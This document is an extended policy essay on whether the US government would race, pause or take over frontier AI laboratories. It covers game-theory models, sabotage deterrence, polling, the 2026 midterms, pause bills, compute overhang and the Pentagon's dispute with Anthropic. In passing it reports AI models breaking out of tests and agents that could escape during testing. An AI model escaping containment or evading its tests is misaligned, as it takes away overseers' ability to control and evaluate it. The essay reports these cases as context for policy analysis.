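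Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat a trust dilemma as only one of four possibilities. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the benefit of a safe win. For two equally capable states competing for a prize that only one can have, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

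- If a catastrophe costs less than about 0.76 times the value of winning, both states race.
- If it costs between 0.76 and about 2.2 times as much, each state pauses only if it expects the other to.
- If it costs more than that, each state pauses whatever the other does.

In the fourth possibility, the leading state fears a catastrophe and pauses, but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races. This would be the hardest case for Washington, because an American pause would encourage China to race, as critics of a pause predict.

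Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states in their model choose only once and cannot continue development with extra precautions. They also acknowledge that it treats each country as a single rational actor, although a governing party facing an election may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

*The Manhattan Trap* is also weak as a forecast because it assumes that leaders understand the danger. Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction if they lack concrete evidence. A president who puts the risk near zero would still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk is.

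The other weakness is that a government may accelerate without aiming for superintelligence, perhaps because it wants better cyber defences or faster growth. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military systems are hard to tell apart. They hope that a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI work. But the companies closest to superintelligence already use the same laboratories and data centres for that work and for commercial models, so officials might support such a project without deciding to start one.

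### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would not try to use AI to dominate its rivals because it would expect them to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks, but they think this deterrence may soon exist between the major powers anyway and suggest ways to make it stable.

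Before the shock, a lone racer in the worked game has a 90% chance of winning. If the threat of sabotage cut that to 57% or less, a state whose rival was pausing would do better to pause too. Critics see the main problem in the harm from sabotage and any retaliation, which this calculation leaves out.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising but warn that it could lead to military escalation. They expect deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. Better security could also make deterrence more dangerous, because if data centres became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a state could threaten them only with missiles.

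The same two researchers and Rendall doubt that a nuclear power would bomb another's data centres to stop research that looked harmless. They think it might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. The threat of bombing may therefore be least believable early on, when limited sabotage might be enough, and most believable when both sides are already close to war.

A government might also accelerate because it expected sabotage. It might hurry to finish its project before an attack came, and might move its best researchers and chips to a few well-guarded sites. Katzke and Futerman point out that concentrating the project would make it easier to destroy in a single strike.

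## Why might a government pause?

A government might pause frontier AI development because it fears what its laboratories are building, although fear of a rival gives it reason to speed them up. After a capability shock, officials may doubt that anyone can control the next model, or may want time to find out what the current one can do. Voters may also demand a halt.

### The case for building the brakes

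In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that countries should be able to restrain AI development when safety requires it. His main reason is that developers must learn to control each generation of AI before they build the next, and competition may leave them too little time. AI systems can do much of this safety research, but they also need time. Carlsmith thinks that people who accept this danger and still reject any serious slowdown have no plan for cases where only a slowdown would work.

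Carlsmith wants governments to start "building the brakes" so that they can halt AI development if the evidence of danger becomes stronger, but he does not call for an immediate halt. Within a country, a company would have to convince a neutral body that its next step was safe, much as aircraft makers and nuclear operators do. Agreement between rival countries would be much harder. Still, he thinks a large coalition could use its control over AI chips to hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, though probably not for decades.

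Most of this is a recommendation, but Carlsmith also thinks it fairly likely that governments will adopt strict domestic rules as AI visibly changes the world. He is unsure whether the rules would be enough, and he sees political will as the main obstacle. Mutual restraint can be stable if both sides fear a catastrophe, as in the worked game. But a leader who dismisses the danger, as Trump did in September, has no reason to want even a joint pause.

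### What officials would gain from a delay

Security agencies usually deal with a dangerous capability by limiting who has it. This can work if the danger comes from customers, but not if spies might steal the model or its agents might escape during testing. The surest way to prevent theft or escape is not to train the model. But agencies also want powerful models for themselves, as the NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests, so they would probably press for a halt to training only if they doubted that even they could control the model.

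A short delay is easier to defend. An official who was unsure how serious a shock was could propose a 60-day halt to training and cite Henry Smyth's argument about the hydrogen bomb, that waiting is easier to reverse than going ahead. Testers could use the time to check the laboratory's claims, and the country would lose little if the alarm proved false.

Carlsmith prefers a series of checkpoints. At each one, developers would show that the next step is safe enough. Officials could adjust the standard as they learned more, or if less careful projects were catching up. He warns against imagining a single pause in which researchers solve the problem before the race resumes.

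### Do voters want a pause?

Roughly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. The figure was 63% in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and 64% in a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In September, majorities in both parties held this view, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

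Majorities also support a halt when pollsters ask about one directly. In *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, supported a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes another survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

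These results probably overstate the demand for a pause. The 68% comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, whose question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted only one of them. Yes-or-no questions also don't let people choose something milder. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters who were offered alternatives chose mandatory safety and security standards over every other option. The institute concludes that most voters prefer measures for safe deployment to an outright ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A government could therefore satisfy many of the people who say they support a pause by imposing strict standards and letting training continue.

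### Does support survive a mention of China?

Most voters do not seem to share Trump's view that competition with China should come first. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between careful development and a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most voters in a Change Research survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it.

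| Poll | Sample | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards against each of several alternatives | Standards won each time |
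| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

However, in the two questions that mention China, respondents could choose caution or stricter rules, but not a halt to training. The questions also described a loss of national standing, which people may mind less than a fall in their pension savings. In an earlier Change Research survey, most voters supported keeping America's lead in the AI race and slowing China's progress.

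Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, while 22% thought it unimportant. Only 26% of people under 30 thought it that important, compared with 56% of those 65 and over. Young people are also the most likely to say that AI is moving too fast, but they vote less than older people, which weakens the pressure on politicians to slow it down.

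In the same survey, 36% of adults thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. If so many Americans already believe their country is behind, a Chinese breakthrough may alarm them less than it alarms officials who thought the United States was ahead.

### What the midterms showed

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and that opposition to data centres helped decide important races. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. That is high for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, but the question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills or a nearby building site rather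 than superintelligence. The figure also doesn't show whether they cared more about AI than about prices or health care.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that AI was on the ballot only through local measures on data centres. Most of the restrictions passed, but 21 of them were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) describes Democratic candidates who campaigned successfully against data centres in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere, but also a strong national swing against Republicans, which would have helped many of these candidates anyway.

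Campaign spending does not reliably show what voters wanted. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compares two funding networks. Public First, which supports stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many were in safe seats. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) finds that most of the cryptocurrency and AI industries' combined spending in competitive races went to losing candidates.

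Leading the Future's clearest success came in a June primary, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Bores lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Other legislators could conclude that writing an AI law is politically dangerous, although the legislators who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado won seats in Congress.

### What Congress might do

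A March 2026 bill would go much further than the standards most voters prefer. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office presented it as a "reasonable pause" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on AI and its effects on energy and the environment, according to Mollenkamp's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres.

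The bill in the Data for Progress poll deals with training. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a bill that would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and tell the government to seek international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

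Bernie Sanders's Democratic allies have been cautious about his push to pause AI. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely presidential candidates were avoiding the idea. Representative Ro Khanna backed a pause on building data centres in three states. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had sponsored the data-centre bill, but her chief of staff would not comment on halting AI itself. Some Democrats also share Trump's concern about the race with China. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that Senator John Fetterman called the data-centre moratorium "China First".

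Even a united Democratic majority would face a presidential veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If Trump objects to a pause, one is therefore unlikely before his term ends in January 2029, unless an event changes his mind or turns many Republicans in Congress against him. A Democratic majority could still hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his agreement, and some members are already promising to.

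### Do warning shots change policy?

Supporters of a pause often hope that a warning shot will prompt one. A clear incident could briefly make officials willing to take measures they had ruled out a month earlier. Carlsmith expects political will to change as evidence of the dangers accumulates and AI affects more people's lives, and he warns against judging what is possible by today's politics. Sceptics reply that governments will explain an incident away, blame it on one company, or fix only the fault that caused it.

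July's break-in at Hugging Face was a fair test of how a government responds to a capability shock, since it did limited harm and suggested that much worse was possible. It changed minds inside the industry. Townhall (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter calling for a slower pace, and the executives' calls followed in September. But the government responded with an accord that it could not enforce. All the reactions that sceptics predict occurred that year. Trump dismissed the alarm, the June order singled out Anthropic, and Anthropic got Fable back by training a classifier to block one technique.

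Public opinion seems to have moved little. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in February, before the break-in and the executives' warnings, and 64% in September. The comparison is rough because the pollsters worded their questions differently and 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, but it should still have shown a larger change if July had transformed opinion. Researchers could test this better by describing an incident to a random half of survey respondents and comparing their answers with the other half's.

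The incidents of 2026 therefore support the sceptics, but they had few visible victims. After Fukushima, which did far more visible damage, lasting change came mainly where a strong movement already wanted it. Supporters of a pause in the United States were poorly prepared in July. By December they had a bill, a public request from Anthropic's chief executive for a power to halt development, and allies about to take over congressional committees.

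The kind of incident would matter as much as its severity. Officials could treat a criminal's misuse of a model as a police matter, and they could punish a single company for carelessness. A general halt to training would seem justified mainly if any leading laboratory could have caused the same harm and none could explain how to prevent it.

### The 2023 debate

Many of the arguments about a pause date from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. That autumn, people worried about AI risk debated the idea online. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post summarising the debate, notes that none of the participants would defend a simple six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. They preferred four other positions:

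- A surgical pause would begin just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less than the leader's advantage over its rivals.
- A regulatory pause would last until a government agency could test and license new models.
- A total stop would continue indefinitely, because even testing a very powerful AI might be unsafe.
- With no pause, safety researchers would keep getting better models to study.

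Some premises of that debate no longer hold. In the post's example of a surgical pause, China is two years behind, so the pause could last almost two years. Few people would assume such a long lead after DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched a leading American model within months of that model's release. Nora Belrose, a participant in the debate, argued that safety researchers needed advanced models to experiment on. They now have models that break out of tests and can do part of the research, so a pause would be more useful to them than it would have been in 2023, provided they could keep using those models.

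The politics have changed too. Holly Elmore, who led protests against AI, argued in 2023 that campaigners should appeal to the public because it already disliked the technology. The polls and the midterms suggest she was right about public opinion, though no law has followed. The main disagreement is still unresolved. David Manheim, another participant in the debate, concluded that it came mostly from different predictions about how hard AI would be to control, and much less from different values.

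### What happens when a pause ends?

If a compute overhang built up during a pause, capabilities would jump suddenly when development resumed. Developers would lose a benefit of gradual progress, the chance to find faults in weaker systems first. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, companies could get about 1.7 times as much from the same chips after a six-month pause, and eight times as much after two years. Any new data centres would add to the jump.

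The danger is therefore much smaller for a short pause. Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly if companies could not run large experiments. A government could reduce the overhang further by limiting new data centres as well as training, which would mean combining the two Sanders bills. Or it could raise the capability limit in steps, so that companies did not use all their accumulated resources at once.

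Another participant in the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett, feared that a pause might never end. Temporary bans sometimes become permanent, and a regulator that demanded proof of safety might never receive it. Belrose expected that the decision to resume would become a political fight with little connection to the research. Under the bill to ban superintelligence, the pause ends when a regulator sets rules, not on a fixed date, so a slow or hostile regulator could prolong it for years. An expiry date would prevent that but might end the pause before anyone had solved the problem. As a compromise, the pause could expire unless Congress voted to renew it.

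An international pause might be especially hard to end well. Carlsmith points out that a country that wanted to resume development would have to show inspectors why its next model was safe, and the evidence might include its most valuable technical secrets. The country might refuse to share that evidence if it expected inspectors to pass it to a rival. The pause could then continue because no country could prove its model was safe without risking its secrets, or it could collapse when one side lost patience.

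### Would a rival catch up?

A country that pauses alone loses some of its lead. Using the same eight-month estimate, Carlsmith calculates that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader stood still, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain. Its range is 5 to 14 months, so the first developer could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. If AI systems took over more of the research, catching up could take less time.

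These figures are compatible with a pause of several months, but a long pause would be risky unless the rival stopped too. Carlsmith thinks some advocates of restraint have been too quick to dismiss the possibility that an authoritarian state could use AI to gain permanent dominance. He is equally worried that too few people might control the most powerful AI if one country became strong enough to impose a pause on all the others, or if countries merged their projects to make them easier to supervise.

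### What would a delay cost?

Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wants AI laboratories to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and spend at least 75% of their compute on serving businesses, researchers and the public. He points out in Townhall that cancer kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year. If advanced AI would cure it, each year of delay would mean more deaths. A government could present the restrictions Thayer wants as a way to get cures sooner, which might appeal to conservatives who would reject anything called a pause.

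Carlsmith offers a rough way to compare the harms and benefits of waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's future, at about 0.1% from causes other than AI. Suppose safe superintelligence would prevent both these deaths and these catastrophes. A year's delay would then be worthwhile for people alive today if it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 points would be enough to make it worthwhile for humanity's long-term future.

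Suppose a first year of delay cut the danger from 10% to 8%, and a second cut it to 7.5%. The first year would pass both tests. The second would be worth it for humanity's future but not for people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, and at that rate even the first year would not be worth it for people alive today. The result depends on how fast the danger falls, not on how great it is at the start. Officials could learn how fast it was falling during a pause only if they let safety researchers keep working on advanced models.

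## Would a government take over the AI laboratories?

A government might decide that it could not halt or speed up frontier AI while private companies controlled the models. The US government shows little sign of wanting to own or run the laboratories, but it wants a say in who uses their models and for what. It spent most of 2026 in court with a laboratory that tried to limit what the armed forces could do with its AI.

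### Aschenbrenner's government project

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction of a takeover in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

He expected a sudden change of mood in Washington to trigger the project. AI agents would start doing the work of programmers and other office staff, officials would realise how easily China could steal the models, and the government would go from indifference to treating AI as an emergency, as it did with Covid in early 2020. The leading laboratories and cloud companies would then agree, more or less voluntarily, to join a single effort. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for huge amounts of chips and power.

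Aschenbrenner did not think the state had to own the companies. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But if officials ran the merged project from day to day, it would be hard nationalisation whoever held the shares.

### Control without ownership

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in the same year that such a project was unlikely. They expect the US government to gain control gradually by combining milder tools, and to take over completely only as a last resort. They list 13 groups of tools, including limits on customers, security rules, vetting of staff and government shareholdings. For example, if officials feared that spies would steal a model, they could impose security rules and leave the laboratory's commercial business alone.

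Cheng and Katzke doubt that a full takeover is practical. Google and Microsoft are each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business. A takeover would wipe out much of their shareholders' wealth and bring years of lawsuits. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and that cost has risen since Cheng and Katzke wrote. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the most any company has raised in a share listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors valued the company at well over $1 trillion.

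Critics reply that these obstacles matter for an ordinary technology, but that a president who believed superintelligence was months away would probably find the money and push for the legal authority. That is a fair point, but Cheng and Katzke also question whether the government would need to own the laboratories. If officials can already decide who gets a model, buying the company adds little. A takeover would become attractive mainly if they wanted a power that milder tools could not give them, such as choosing what a laboratory trains next.

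### Four stages and four triggers

The Cairo Review also predicts gradual escalation and divides it into stages. The table compares those stages with what the US government had done by early December 2026.

| Stage | What the government gains | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports, tests and information about large data centres | Largely voluntary |
| Conditional permission | A say over training runs, releases and customers | Improvised for particular models |
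| Operational integration | Secret projects, priority access to chips and power, secure sites | Partly begun |
| Hard nationalisation | Ownership or direct operation | Not begun |

The US government has not moved through these stages in order. The Fable 5 directive in June was a strong use of conditional permission, although the government still relied on companies to volunteer much of its information. Integration has also begun. The Cairo Review says that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted government cybersecurity teams could now use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud. There is no public sign that the government directs a laboratory's chips or runs its own secret training.

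The Cairo Review names four triggers that could move the United States to operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in cyberattack, biology or automated research.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or jump in capability, or cannot evaluate it themselves.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access to them.
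- A rival makes a breakthrough, or evidence emerges that it has combined frontier AI with its military in a way that threatens America's lead.

Milder versions of the first three triggers have already occurred: Mythos Preview, the break-in at Hugging Face and the armed forces' use of Claude in wartime. None led to a takeover, so the triggers are a better guide to what would worry officials than to when they would seize a company. A Chinese breakthrough remains the least tested trigger, because DeepSeek's R1 did not put China ahead.

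### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

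In January 2026 the department asked for "unrestricted use" of Claude for all lawful purposes, according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department wanted neither. By the spokesman's account, the two sides agreed on the limits but not on who should enforce them. Anthropic wanted assurances from the department, which did not want a supplier to be able to veto a lawful operation.

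Emil Michael, the undersecretary who runs the Pentagon's research, later described a much wider disagreement, saying in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that Anthropic's terms also ruled out managing battles and developing weapons. If so, the company was refusing much of the work an army buys software to do. But OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two limits Anthropic describes therefore cannot easily explain why the government treated it so harshly.

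#### The order of 27 February

On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. He and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also called the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government normally uses that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Government lawyers later retreated from the ban on all business, and the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend says the ban has no legal effect.

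Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department then ended its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using the company on Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, Hickey wrote for the legal site Lawfare.

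#### Two laws and two results

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Must the company have a bad motive? | Yes | No |

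In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim". She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had violated its right to free speech.

The judges in Washington gave more weight to military needs. In April they weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if the Pentagon distrusted Claude, it could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

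Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during fighting. The majority found this fear reasonable and considered it irrelevant that Anthropic meant no harm, but the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

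The Pentagon has a reasonable case for replacing a supplier whose product might stop working in battle. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California ruling gave too little weight to that risk. But the risk better explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude than why the president told every civilian agency to stop too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the company in a brief that called the Pentagon's procedure a "sham", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.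 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's ban stays in force unless the full court reverses this ruling too.

#### Why the government expelled the company

This was the most direct fight yet between the US government and a laboratory over who controls a model, and the government responded by excluding the company. It could do so because it had other suppliers. If only one laboratory had a model that the armed forces needed, excluding it would hurt the Pentagon as well, and officials would have a stronger reason to seize the laboratory.

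The government found Anthropic hard to give up even though it had other suppliers. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

If the September ruling stands, officials can also exclude a laboratory from defence work without showing that it has any hostile purpose. The former officials warn that the threat of exclusion will discourage companies from setting safeguards that the Pentagon dislikes. The government would then have more control over how the armed forces use AI without owning any part of the laboratories.

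### Public stakes and talk of nationalisation

Trump has shown more interest in sharing the laboratories' profits than in running them. On 5 June he told reporters that the public could become partners in the AI companies and called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out of the plan.

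The government was still exploring the idea later that month (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). When *Time* asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His administration already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

A minority stake would not let officials decide what a company trains or releases unless it came with special voting rights. It might also make a pause less likely, because halting training would probably lower the share price. A government that had promised voters a share of AI profits would then lose money and popularity by ordering a pause.

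Nationalisation has been raised openly in Congress, but only as an option. The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and interprets the phrase as early contingency planning. On the left, Ackerman (2026) goes much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and calling for it to be taken away from "oligarchs". Conservatives worried about superintelligence and socialists worried about billionaires might therefore support the same takeover, though they would probably disagree about what to do with the laboratories afterwards.

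### Would a takeover stop the race or speed it up?

A takeover could make a halt easier. Slowing one laboratory achieves little if others are close behind, but a government that runs them all as one project can stop them together. Its main concern is then how close the nearest foreign rival is. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* relies on this kind of central control.

A merged project could also move faster. The laboratories could share discoveries and pool their chips, and public money would protect them from nervous investors. A state project would escape some limits on private companies. It would have no customers to lose, could hide its accidents more easily, and would not have to accept terms of use like the ones Anthropic defended. The president in the "Arms race" scenario merges the leading laboratories to go faster.

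According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already treat the Pentagon dispute and Anthropic's work inside the NSA as proof that American laboratories must serve the state. A formal takeover would strengthen that belief even if Washington intended to slow AI development. China might then speed up its own laboratories, which would make it harder for Washington to stop the American project.

The effect of a takeover would depend largely on why the government acted. Officials might merge the laboratories to control them after an accident at home, but if they were reacting to a Chinese breakthrough, they would probably do it to beat China. The merged project would then have little reason to use its power to stop development.

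### A state project or regulated companies?

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how a government could make a state AGI project safer, without saying whether such a project is likely or desirable. She worries mainly that a project founded to win a race might be unable to change course. She wants its leaders to keep checking whether they can control systems more intelligent than people, and to be ready to abandon the race if they cannot.

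She proposes seven safety features, including internal audits, plans for dealing with rivals and limits on automated research. Several of them would directly help a government to pause:

- Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.
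- Both technical staff and leaders can call an emergency halt. At set checkpoints, work continues only if developers show that the next step is safe.
- Congress gives a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject new training runs.
- A separate group develops ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.

For urgent reports, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending intelligence warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials often learn of new AI abilities late, and a similar system would address this.

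The board is the most important feature and the hardest to protect. A president who started the project to beat China would have to accept that a few experts could stop it. The Pentagon refused to let Anthropic veto particular uses of one product, so it would probably resist a board with power over the whole programme.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) prefers to leave development to private companies. People and governments around the world, including investors from rival countries, would buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and could block a product or stop the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies.

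He argues that this would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, and at about 0.96 for an American state project, even if every American had an equal stake in it. He also argues that foreign owners would have less reason to sabotage a company or race against it.

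Bostrom's comparison covers who owns the technology, but poorer people would face the same danger without being able to afford shares. He also discusses a government promise not to nationalise the companies, and partly recognises its weakness, which is that the government would have most reason to break it when the companies were most powerful. AI companies might earn enormous profits while employing few people, which would make them tempting targets for politicians.

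The two proposals overlap. Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly. He suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a board to monitor it continuously, which would already be soft nationalisation. For a pause, the main difference is who could order it. Hastings-Woodhouse gives that power to a board inside the project, while Bostrom gives it to a government that does not run the company. A regulator that has not staked its reputation on a project's success may find it easier to stop the project, but it also knows less about what is happening inside.

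### The bomb and the railways

People who expect a government AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project. The comparison is strongest on secrecy. Bostrom notes that only a few members of Congress knew about the wartime project and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. An AI project kept equally secret could avoid most of the public pressure that might otherwise slow it.

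The comparison between AI and atomic energy is weak on ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission control of the country's nuclear materials and the plants that made them. But the government had paid for those plants, and there was no commercial nuclear industry to take over. Companies and universities continued to operate many of the sites under contract. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors.

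Two features of the 1946 Act might transfer to AI. It treated information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private researcher had produced it, and a similar rule could stop laboratories from publishing dangerous methods. It also made the government the sole owner of the nuclear weapons program, so Truman could have halted work on the hydrogen bomb at any time, although central control gave him no reason to do so.

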